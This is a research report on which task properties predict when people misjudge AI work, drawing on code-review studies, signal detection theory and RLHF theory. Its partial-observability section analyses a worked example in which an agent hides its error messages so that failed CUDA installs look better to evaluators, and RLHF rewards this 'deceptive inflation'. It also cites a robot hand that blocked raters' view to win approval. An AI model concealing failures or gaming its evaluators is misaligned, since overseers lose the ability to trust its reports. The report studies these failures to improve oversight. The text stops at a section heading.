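# Which Task Properties Predict When People Misjudge AI Work

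## What counts as misjudging AI work, and the five task properties

When an AI system produces work such as a program, a summary or a forecast, somebody usually has to decide whether it is good enough to use. People sometimes misjudge it, either by accepting work that contains mistakes or by rejecting work that is fine.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of misjudgment in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code on request. One task was to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The researchers had the agent write "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than", so the code also merged a class that ended at ten with another that began at ten. It still passed the task's automatic checks. Twelve people spent an average of almost nine minutes on this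 version, and one of them fixed the mistake. Their average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.08 out of 5, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In ordinary use, approval of this kind is often the last check before the work takes effect. Human verdicts also shape the AI systems themselves, because many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into three steps. People rate or compare samples of a model's output. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Then they adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The original model is therefore trained to produce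 outputs that people approve of, which may not be correct. The paper cites an experiment in which raters saw flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference in the images. A wrong verdict in training can thus teach the model to produce more bad outputs, rather than letting through just one as it would in ordinary use.

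Five task properties could plausibly predict when people misjudge AI work: hidden information, pressure on the AI to win approval, chance in the outcomes, steps that depend on earlier steps, and rules that the person checking does not know. This grouping is a hypothesis, and most of the relevant experiments had other purposes.

### Two kinds of error, and how sure people feel

In this report, the evaluator is the person who decides whether an AI output is right or good enough. To show that an evaluator has erred, a researcher needs a ground truth, which is the best available verdict on the output, obtained independently of that evaluator. Sometimes the ground truth is easy to establish. Dissanayake and colleagues knew which programs were wrong because they had broken them on purpose. In other fields, the ground truth is the judgment of an expert panel or an event that happens months later.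 A panel can also be mistaken, in which case some of the evaluator's apparent errors are the panel's.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that they reject as wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) measured both. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should hold whenever the function works properly. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their false rejection rate was therefore 26%, and their false acceptance rate was 51%, about what random guessing would produce.

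Confidence is well calibrated when it matches success, so that about 80% of the verdicts an evaluator gives with 80% confidence turn out right. Rating scales from 1 to 5 do not allow such an exact test, but they show whether people feel surer when they are right, and mostly people did not. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale of 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not the programmer judged it correctly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 43 people failed to fix a planted mistake and gave a usable confidence rating, and 34 of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that waits for its reviewers to feel unsure will therefore miss most misjudgements, which is a reason to look for warning signs in the task instead.

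### Accuracy, discrimination and readiness to accept

The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth. It is a poor measure of how well someone catches mistakes, because it also depends on how many mistakes the work contains.

Take an evaluator who accepts 60% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones. If 20 outputs in 100 are wrong, this person rejects 8 of them and accepts 72 of the 80 right ones, for an accuracy of 80%. Now suppose the AI improves and only 5 in 100 are wrong. The evaluator rejects 2 of the 5 and accepts 85.5 of the 95 right ones, on average, and accuracy rises to 87.5%. The evaluator has got no better at catching errors and still misses three in every five. (The sum assumes that the evaluator's habits stay the same as mistakes become rarer, which may not be true of real people.)

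Someone who approved everything unread would be right 80% of the time in the first situation and 95% in the second, so this evaluator's checking adds nothing to accuracy in the first and lowers it in the second. The checking may still be worthwhile if a wrong output does much more damage than a needless rejection. In the first situation, it reduces the share of approved outputs that are wrong from 20% to about 14% (12 of 84).

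The false acceptance rate can mislead too when it stands alone. An evaluator can lower it simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics with roots in radar research, deals with this by separating two quantities. Imagine that every output leaves the evaluator with some impression of quality. Right outputs leave a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the evaluator accepts whatever falls above some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* (read "d-prime"), and it measures the ability to tell right from wrong. The position of the threshold is *c*, and it measures the general readiness to accept. With *R* for the share of right outputs accepted and *W* for the share of wrong outputs accepted:

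*d′* = z(*R*) − z(*W*)

*c* = −½ [z(*R*) + z(*W*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A *d′* of zero means the evaluator cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. *c* is negative when the evaluator leans towards accepting outputs and positive when they lean towards rejecting them. For the evaluator in the example, *d′* is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0, and *c* is about −0.8. An evaluator with the same *d′* and a *c* of zero would accept roughly 30% of wrong outputs and 70% of right ones.

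| Evaluator | Accepts wrong outputs | Accepts right outputs | Accuracy, 20 wrong in 100 | Accuracy, 5 wrong in 100 | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 60% | 90% | 80% | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| Equally able, stricter | 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 95% | 0 |

The stricter evaluator would rank well ahead in a study that counted only the mistakes people caught, but last in one that counted only accuracy.

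*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to people who receive advice from an AI, pooling ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When the advice contradicted their own first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Using the formulas above, these averages give a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly +0.6, compared with about 0.6 and −0.3 for Kaufman and Murali's programmers. Figures from pooled averages are rough, but they suggest that both groups were poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, and that the advised people leaned towards rejecting the answers while the programmers leaned towards accepting them. A likely reason is that the advised people had already committed themselves to a different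 answer, while the programmers had only the AI's assertion to react to. If so, a scheme that forecasts only "more error" for a task omits the direction of the error, which a user would also want to know.

When evaluators give grades instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure discrimination without fixing a threshold. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts said how far they agreed with an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of those ratings contained planted errors. When a planted error was paired at random with a correct rating, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the usual assumptions, that corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.0, the same as for the evaluator in the example.

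How high reviewers' *d′* must be depends on how many missed errors and false alarms an organisation can tolerate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that reviewers need a *d′* of z(1 − α) + z(1 − ε) to catch a share 1 − ε of errors while wrongly flagging a share α of good work. Catching 90% of errors while flagging 10% of good work requires a *d′* of 2.56, far above anything in the studies just described. The paper proposes testing reviewers on new cases that someone else has already adjudicated, with planted errors where natural ones are too rare. Even with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of *d′* in the paper's illustration is about 0.25, so noise in small experiments can easily look like a difference between tasks.

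### Five properties from a textbook

The five candidate features have a precedent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook that classifies the situations in which an AI agent may have to act. It calls such a situation a task environment, which here means everything outside the AI that its actions affect and that determines whether the work succeeds. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the book's second chapter, lists seven distinctions: an environment may be fully or partially observable, single-agent or multi-agent, deterministic or nondeterministic, episodic or sequential, static or dynamic, discrete or continuous, and known or unknown.

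Five of the seven properties also apply to the person who checks the work. The other two seem less promising, because a finished output normally doesn't change while someone reads it, and whether the agent acted in discrete moves or a continuous stream makes no obvious difference to a reader.

| Property | For the acting agent | For the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial observability | Its sensors miss part of the state of the environment | The evaluator sees only part of the information that decides whether the output is right | A manager approves a summary of a contract without having the contract |
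| Adversarial pressure | Other agents share the environment, sometimes as opponents | Training, selection or instruction pushes the AI to win approval whether or not it is right | A developer trains a support chatbot on customers' satisfaction scores |
| Stochasticity | The current state and the action do not fully settle what happens next | Good work can turn out badly and bad work well | A sound forecast gives rain an 80% chance, and the day stays dry |
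| Sequential dependence | A decision now can affect later ones | Later steps build on earlier ones, so an early error carries forward | A wrong exchange rate at the top of a spreadsheet spoils every total below |
| Unknown dynamics | It lacks the rules that link actions to outcomes | The evaluator does not know the rules by which actions lead to results | Somebody who never learned chess judges a chess move |

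The third column differs from the second in more than wording, because the textbook describes a task as the acting agent meets it, and the evaluator may be in a very different position. A coding agent can read a whole codebase and run the program as often as it needs to, so it can observe nearly everything relevant, while the person in charge reads a paragraph about the result and sees hardly any of it. Sometimes the person knows more than the agent, as when a client knows what a report is for but never told the AI. *Environment types*, a university slide that uses the textbook's headings, marks chess as fully observable and taxi driving as not. That is correct for the player and the driver, but a person who learns only who won the chess game has seen none of the moves.

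Of the five properties, adversarial pressure differs most from the textbook property it is based on. The study notes *task environments* point out that, in the textbook's sense, two parties in one environment may be partners or rivals. An AI and its evaluator are always two parties, so the number of agents can't predict misjudgment. Misjudgment could instead depend on whether some process has favoured outputs that please the evaluator. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. The robot hand had none, and RLHF creates this pressure whenever approval and correctness diverge.

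The word "unknown" can cause a different confusion, because it describes somebody's knowledge and not the world. Alex's Notes, another set of reading notes on the book, give two examples. A solitaire player knows all the rules but can't see all the cards, while somebody starting a new computer game may see the entire map but have no idea what the buttons do. An evaluator can be in either position, and the remedies differ. Showing the missing cards helps the solitaire player, but showing more of the map doesn't help the person new to the computer game.

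"Properties of the task" is therefore a loose description, because only chance and dependence between steps belong to the work itself. Partial observability depends on what somebody chose to show the evaluator, adversarial pressure depends on how a developer trained or instructed the AI, and unknown dynamics depend on who is checking. For example, a tax return has unknown dynamics for most people but not for a tax adviser. Having unknown dynamics is therefore nearly the same as the evaluator lacking expertise, and an experiment has to vary the two separately to attribute an effect to either one.

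### What a predictor has to beat

The five properties are useful only if they predict misjudgment better than a general rating of difficulty does, on tasks that were not used to develop the scheme. Otherwise, a company that wants to know which of fifty kinds of AI work its staff will misjudge most could simply ask how hard each kind is.

Task difficulty is an alternative predictor, but an uneven one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that tasks people find easy also tend to be easy for language models. But for the larger and more heavily tuned models, they found no range of easy tasks where either the model made no errors or human supervisors could spot them. A low difficulty rating therefore doesn't justify skipping checks.

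Difficulty may also affect one kind of error much more than the other. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well AI models check other models' answers. On harder problems the checkers accepted fewer of the right answers, but difficulty had no consistent link with how well they caught wrong ones. This is partly because a checker that works out its own answer to a hard problem often gets it wrong, and then rejects a correct answer that disagrees with its own. People who check by solving the problem themselves could make the same mistake, but this study doesn't show that they do.

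Two functions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment led people to make opposite errors. For a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, 92% of judgements on the correct assertion were right, but only 10% of those on the incorrect one were. For another function, match_parens, 82% of judgements on the incorrect assertion were right, but only 18% of those on the correct one were. The errors were therefore mostly false acceptances for the first function and false rejections for the second. Each percentage is based on a small number of judgements, around 14 on average across the study. A difficulty score for each function would not have predicted this difference, and apparently neither would the five properties, since both are short functions that a programmer can see in full. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but that did not explain the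 gap in accuracy between them.

The tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also looked alike. All six were short Python functions, each with one planted mistake that the checks did not catch. The share of people who fixed the mistake ranged from 8% for the class timetable to 75% for a billing task. The researchers had tried out the tasks beforehand and did not expect this spread. A good predictor should forecast such differences. Explaining them afterwards is much easier, because anyone with five labels and six tasks can find some combination that fits.

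The five properties should also be compared with other simple explanations. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) rates each task's "verifiability" from 0 to 1, based on how far software can check the output automatically. The paper uses this rating and the task's novelty to estimate how much human effort the work will need. It does not forecast human error, but a single rating of this kind may predict much of what the five properties predict. The size of the mistake matters too. The experts in *EduPanel* detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The evaluators' expertise, time and trust in the AI could also produce differences that look like effects of the task.

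A rough design for a fair test is to have raters who have not seen any error rates label a new set of tasks for the five properties and, separately, for difficulty. Evaluators would then judge outputs already known to be right or wrong for each task. The properties would pass the test if adding them to the difficulty ratings made forecasts of false acceptance and false rejection more accurate.

A task's properties have to be labelled before anyone checks whether people misjudged the work, because some of the properties can be stretched to fit the result. On a plain reading, the class timetable has none of the five: the code and the requirements were on screen, chance played no part, the function was short, the evaluators knew basic Python, and nobody had trained the agent to get that mistake past them. To be useful for prediction, partial observability has to refer to what the evaluator could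 have seen. Casper and colleagues write that limits on time, attention or care can amount to "effective partial observability", which leaves room to argue that the faulty comparison sign was hidden in practice, since almost nobody noticed it. But if every overlooked detail counts as hidden, partial observability is present whenever somebody misses something, so it can't predict when they will.

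## Hidden information: how an evaluator's partial view becomes error

An evaluator who cannot see everything that matters has to guess at the rest, and the verdict then depends on the guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this process mathematically to study what an AI learns through RLHF when the people who rate it see only part of what it does. The model starts with how someone with a limited view forms a preference, so that part also applies to people who check AI work outside training.

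### From hidden events to a preference

In this model, a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the parts the evaluator can't see. A run is the sequence of states the agent passes through as it works. Each state has a reward, a number for how good or bad the evaluator would find it if they knew about it. The true value of a run *s*, written *G*(*s*), is the sum of the rewards of its states.

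Each state in a run produces an observation, such as a line in a log file. The evaluator sees only the sequence of these observations, *o*, and two different runs can produce the same sequence.

From these observations the evaluator forms a belief about what happened. *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability they give to run *s* after seeing *o*. The paper requires only that these probabilities add up to 1, so the belief may be sensible or badly wrong. The evaluator's estimate of the work, *V*(*o*), is the average of the true values of all possible runs, weighted by the belief:

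*V*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*)

Finally, the evaluator compares two pieces of work. If their estimates differ by *D* points, the probability that they prefer the one with the higher estimate is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βD*))

*β* measures how consistently the evaluator's choices follow their estimates. When *β* is 1, they choose the work they rate higher 73% of the time if the ratings differ by 1 point, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5 points.

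A wrong preference can therefore come from a random slip in the choice or from a mistaken belief. Collecting more comparisons averages out the slips but does not correct the mistaken belief.

The model also gives a strong reason to expect partial observability to predict error. If a good run and a bad run produce the same observations, the evaluator's estimate is the same for both. Among such runs, *d′*, the ability to tell right from wrong, is zero, however expert or careful the evaluator is. The evaluator's belief can change only *c*, the general readiness to accept.

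### Why training favours work that looks good

Standard RLHF interprets evaluators' choices as if they had seen each run in full, so it credits each run with the value that their observations suggested. Lang and colleagues consider the case where a given state always produces the same observation and the developers have unlimited comparisons. In that case, RLHF gives the highest rating to the policy, or rule for choosing actions, whose runs look best to evaluators on average.

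To compare how a policy looks with how good it is, the paper defines two errors. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short, or zero. Write *J* for a policy's average true value, *J*obs for its average value as it looks to the evaluator, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for its average overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

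*J*obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

The paper names two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher *E*⁺ than the reference and also a higher *J*obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower *E*⁻ than the reference but also a lower *J*. The evaluator underestimates it less, but the work itself is worse.

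The reference is the best policy by people's actual preferences, as co-author Scott Emmons confirms in an interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). Neither definition includes intent, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without planning to deceive. The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the advisor is better informed but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

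The main theorem compares a policy that only looks best with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. If each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The proof follows from the equation above. The policy that looks best has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J*, so *J*obs − *J*, which equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, must be larger for it. That requires a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both. A higher *E*⁺ together with the higher *J*obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower *E*⁻ together with the lower *J* is overjustification.

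The theorem doesn't establish how large the damage is or how often the two policies differ. An evaluator can also misjudge work without harming training. In one case in the paper, RLHF finds the truly best policy even though people overestimate it.

### Reading a silent log

One of the paper's examples shows both failures. An agent installs graphics card drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only a log. The agent can set its command to discard error messages, so a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log, while a success still shows up.

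Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the error is hidden, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

Suppose the log shows that the agent installed the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. An evaluator who finds these equally likely values the run at −2. If the failure appears in the log, the run is worth −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate from −4 to −2, while the true value falls from −4 to −5.

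If the CUDA installation works half the time, an agent that hides its failures appears to be worth 4.5 points on average but is really worth 3. An agent that logs its failures appears to be worth 3.5 points on average, which is its true value. RLHF selects the agent that hides its failures because it appears to be worth more, a result called deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator removes this incentive. Once they are more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a silent log conceals a failure, they rate silence below an open failure. But suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification, when the agent was right not to try. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a value of 1, but the evaluator puts it at −4.4. RLHF then selects an agent that attempts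 the CUDA installation anyway and logs the failure, because the evaluator prefers an open failure to silence.

The paper's formulas give these averages for the three policies that install the drivers:

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value, CUDA works 50% of the time | Apparent value, evaluator 50% sure that silence hides a failure | True value, CUDA works 10% of the time | Apparent value, evaluator 90% sure |
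|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The direction of the error therefore depends on what the evaluator takes silence to mean. For example, an evaluator might approve any run they think is worth more than zero. If they put the chance of a hidden failure below one in six, they approve every silent log, including all the hidden failures. Above one in six, they reject every silent log, including those of agents that sensibly stopped. Two reviewers could check the same logs and make opposite mistakes, so knowing that a task is partially observable isn't enough to predict whether false acceptances or false rejections will be more common.

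Hidden information doesn't have to bias the average verdict. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about how the environment works. For this person *J*obs equals *J*. If the agent always hides its failures and never stops early, for example, they know that a silent log means a failure and correctly value it at −5. If the agent sometimes stops and sometimes hides a failure, they could still be wrong about single runs, but these errors would cancel out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and knowing the policy exactly is even harder during training, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. But the case suggests that systematic bias requires both a gap in what the evaluator sees and a wrong expectation of how the AI behaves.

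### Correcting for the limited view

Part of the error comes from the training method, which assumes that evaluators saw everything. A developer who knew what each evaluator saw and believed could look for true values that explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs.

Even if we know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly and have unlimited comparisons, several sets of values may explain their choices equally well. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two runs, which is 11. The true values are both 11, but values of 21 with error messages switched off and 1 with them on would produce the same choices. An agent trained on the second set of values would learn to switch off error messages, which the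 correction was supposed to prevent.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity and write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set ker **B** contains every change in the values of runs that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever they observe. The set im **Γ** contains every assignment of values to runs that comes from adding up rewards for states. A change in both sets doesn't affect any of the evaluator's choices, so no amount of feedback can rule it out. The feedback determines everything else except a constant added to every run, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

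Sometimes the evaluator's choices contain enough information to work out the true values, provided the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs. This is the case in the paper's other main example, where an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so silence can mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent never tried. Standard RLHF again goes wrong in both directions. If the evaluator is trusting, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. If the evaluator is suspicious, the agent fills the log with detail that the evaluator doesn't want.

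The authors compared the two methods in four simulated settings, two for each example. The corrected version found the best policy in three of them, and standard RLHF in none. The corrected version failed in the CUDA setting with even odds, where it still learned to hide errors. The authors attribute its success in the other CUDA setting to luck, since the theory predicts ambiguity there too. In a further example, the correction can do even worse than standard RLHF, because some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse policies.

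The corrected method also needs the evaluator's probability for every possible run, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. Approximate probabilities would be enough in some cases, since Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when there is no ambiguity. But people don't think in complete sequences of states.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address this last problem. They describe evaluators as judging a run by its features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Each feature has an actual strength in the run and a strength the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator estimates the run's value by multiplying each believed strength by how much they like or dislike that feature, then adding the results.

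The earlier model explained evaluators' mistakes by the information that reaches them. This change lets the theory also cover mistakes in how they interpret that information, even when they can see everything. For example, an evaluator may have a whole mathematical proof in front of them and be unable to tell whether it is correct.

In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security hole. As far as they know, all four are secure, so their ratings contain no information about how they feel about security holes. A training method could infer that the evaluator likes them, and nothing in the feedback would contradict it. If the evaluator also rates a fifth block and notices a security hole in it, that rating shows how much they dislike the flaw. A developer who knows which holes they noticed and which they missed can then recover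 their true values. For training to work, evaluators therefore have to catch each type of flaw some of the time, but not every instance.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that a developer know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The developer could use any description flexible enough to represent the true beliefs, as long as it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking the description's features from the internal workings of a large AI model. To imitate a person's blind spots, the developer could instruct the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They describe the blind-spot step as the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tried it.

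### Absent and unread information

Information may fail to influence an evaluator's verdict because it never reached them or because they didn't take it in. If "partial observability" refers to what the evaluator could have seen, it covers only information that never reached them. Information they had but didn't take in can cause just as many errors, but it calls for different remedies.

The robot hand that learned to block the raters' view is an early case of absent information. The raters chose between pairs of short video clips, and watching them more carefully would have helped little. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In the model's terms, they changed the observations rather than the evaluators. The case shows the mechanism clearly, but it is an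 anecdote, with no figure for how often the raters were fooled.

The classic example of error from unread information is a 2022 study of summaries, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues). Casper and colleagues cite it as showing that evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. The study's more direct measurement concerns summaries written by people. Workers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and described the flaw. Other workers then received each summary with the original passage and, with no time limit, listed all the problems they could find. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

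The workers could read the whole passage, but its length and the instructions may have discouraged them from doing so. The passages were very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. The researchers told the workers to read only as much as they needed, but also to take enough time to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases.

Some workers also saw eight criticisms written by an AI model, and they found the intended flaw 45% of the time. The AI worked from the same passage, so much of the improvement must have come from flaws that people could have found themselves. The criticisms made little difference to how long workers took. When the AI had written the summaries, workers found something to criticise in 54% of cases without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticisms may have been mistaken, but the help doesn't seem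 to have made people much less careful. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms of their own work valid when workers had AI help, and 73% when they didn't.

AI models have improved greatly since 2022, so the gain from 27% to 45% is a poor guide to how much AI criticism helps today. The unaided figure of 27% should be less dated, because it measures people checking summaries that other people wrote. But those writers were trying to hide the flaw, so the workers faced something close to adversarial pressure as well as information they hadn't read, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also can't distinguish workers who skipped the relevant sentence from those who read it without seeing why it mattered.

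An organisation can find out whether its reviewers overlook information or lack it by changing one thing at a time. If they catch more errors when given more time or a pointer to the right page, they had been overlooking information they already had. If they improve only when given a file they didn't have before, they had lacked the information. Some debate experiments create this lack deliberately by withholding the source text from judges.

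The theorem fits missing information better than overlooked information because its main assumption is that the same state always produces the same observation. Missing information is usually more predictable, because if a log never records a certain event, no reader of the log will see it. Attention varies, so a reviewer may notice a flaw in the morning that they would miss in the afternoon. One could treat an unread page as hidden by counting only what the evaluator takes in as the observation, but this would break the assumption.

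### Tests in simulation and tests on people

Lang and colleagues used a program instead of human evaluators in their experiments. It calculated how often their model evaluator would prefer each run in 28 pairs of runs, and they trained a reward model on those figures. They then varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties for hidden errors and wordy logs. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four settings. This confirms that the training method behaves as the mathematics implies if evaluators behave as Lang and colleagues assume.

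Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow their rule for choosing between runs. They consider the rule an optimistic assumption and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad, but they didn't test this. Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical.

The closest test on people comes from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025), which proposes that people's preferences depend partly on what they think the AI is capable of. A human study confirmed that these beliefs significantly affect the preferences people give, and that simple interventions can change the beliefs. This supports the general claim that evaluators judge AI work through their assumptions about the AI. But the study concerns beliefs about the AI's ability, while an evaluator whose log doesn't show what the AI did needs a belief about what it did. The paper's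 other experimental result, that it is often a mistake for raters to assume the AI will act optimally, comes from simulations.

The two historical cases involved real people, but neither tested the model. OpenAI's researchers came across the robot hand's trick while working on something else. Saunders and colleagues measured how many flaws people found but did not ask what they believed about the parts they hadn't read.

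A fairly simple, direct test would be to show people logs with certain events left out, ask how likely they consider each explanation for the gaps, and then ask whether they would accept the work. If the model is right, the stated probabilities should predict who accepts work with hidden failures and who rejects sound work. The probabilities would also show how much people differ in interpreting the gaps. If most reviewers interpret them the same way, a label for hidden information could predict both that reviewers will make errors and in which direction.

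## Code review: defects that show and defects that do not

Code reviewers can usually read every line, so most of the defects they miss are in code they could have read. Defects differ in whether anything draws attention to them. A silent defect triggers no failed test, warning or other visible sign, so a reviewer has to find it by reading the code closely or thinking of a test that nobody has run yet.

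Silent defects are common in AI-written code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 14,446 fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix problems that users reported in real software. Of these fixes, 18.6% failed a stricter set of tests. The researchers rechecked 60 of the failures and reclassified 8 as correct because the stricter tests were too strict, but most of the 60 were real errors that the ordinary tests had missed. Training a model to pass simple tests would favour errors of this kind.

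*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who work with such code. The respondents found syntax errors the easiest to diagnose. Misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were hard to diagnose, and a program with any of these defects can still run normally.

### One set of tasks, three kinds of code

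Dissanayake and colleagues set out to compare silent defects with visible failures. Each of their 36 participants completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks.

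The correct code and the code with silent defects passed these checks from the start. The code with visible failures did not, and a comment next to the failed checks explained what was wrong. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

| Task | Silent defect | Example that exposes it | Fixed by | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
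| Class timetable | Merges classes that only touch | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Removes a member's repeat check-ins across all classes, instead of within each class | A member attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | A machine's latest reading is not listed first | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
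| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | A member's earlier request is listed second | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | The same tag appears in both spellings | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

In the billing task, the program had to add up each gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version left out refunds as well. If a member pays 40 dollars and gets 40 back, the balance should be zero, but the program returns 40. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A sensible test of the rule on cancelled charges could also miss it, because the faulty program correctly returns 40 for an approved charge of 40 and a cancelled one of 25. To find the defect, the reviewer has to think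 of testing refunds or notice the mistake while reading the code.

### Where the checking went wrong

Few people simply trusted the checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something more to evaluate the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got, and their counts break down as follows:

| How the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checking, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
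| Tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of the 43 misses fall in the first three rows, where the person never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. When people did produce such evidence, they recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases. The difficult step was therefore choosing what to test. (People who think of the right test may also be better at reading its result, so handing the same evidence to everyone might not work as well.)

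This also helps explain why confidence was such a poor guide. A general test that passes feels like confirmation, even if it could not have failed. One participant ran some test cases and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Participants could see the defect in the code, but the contents of the checks were hidden, so they couldn't tell which requirements a pass covered.

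People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. People who gave higher ratings overall were not measurably more thorough than others.

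### Proficiency, time and the effect of a recent failure

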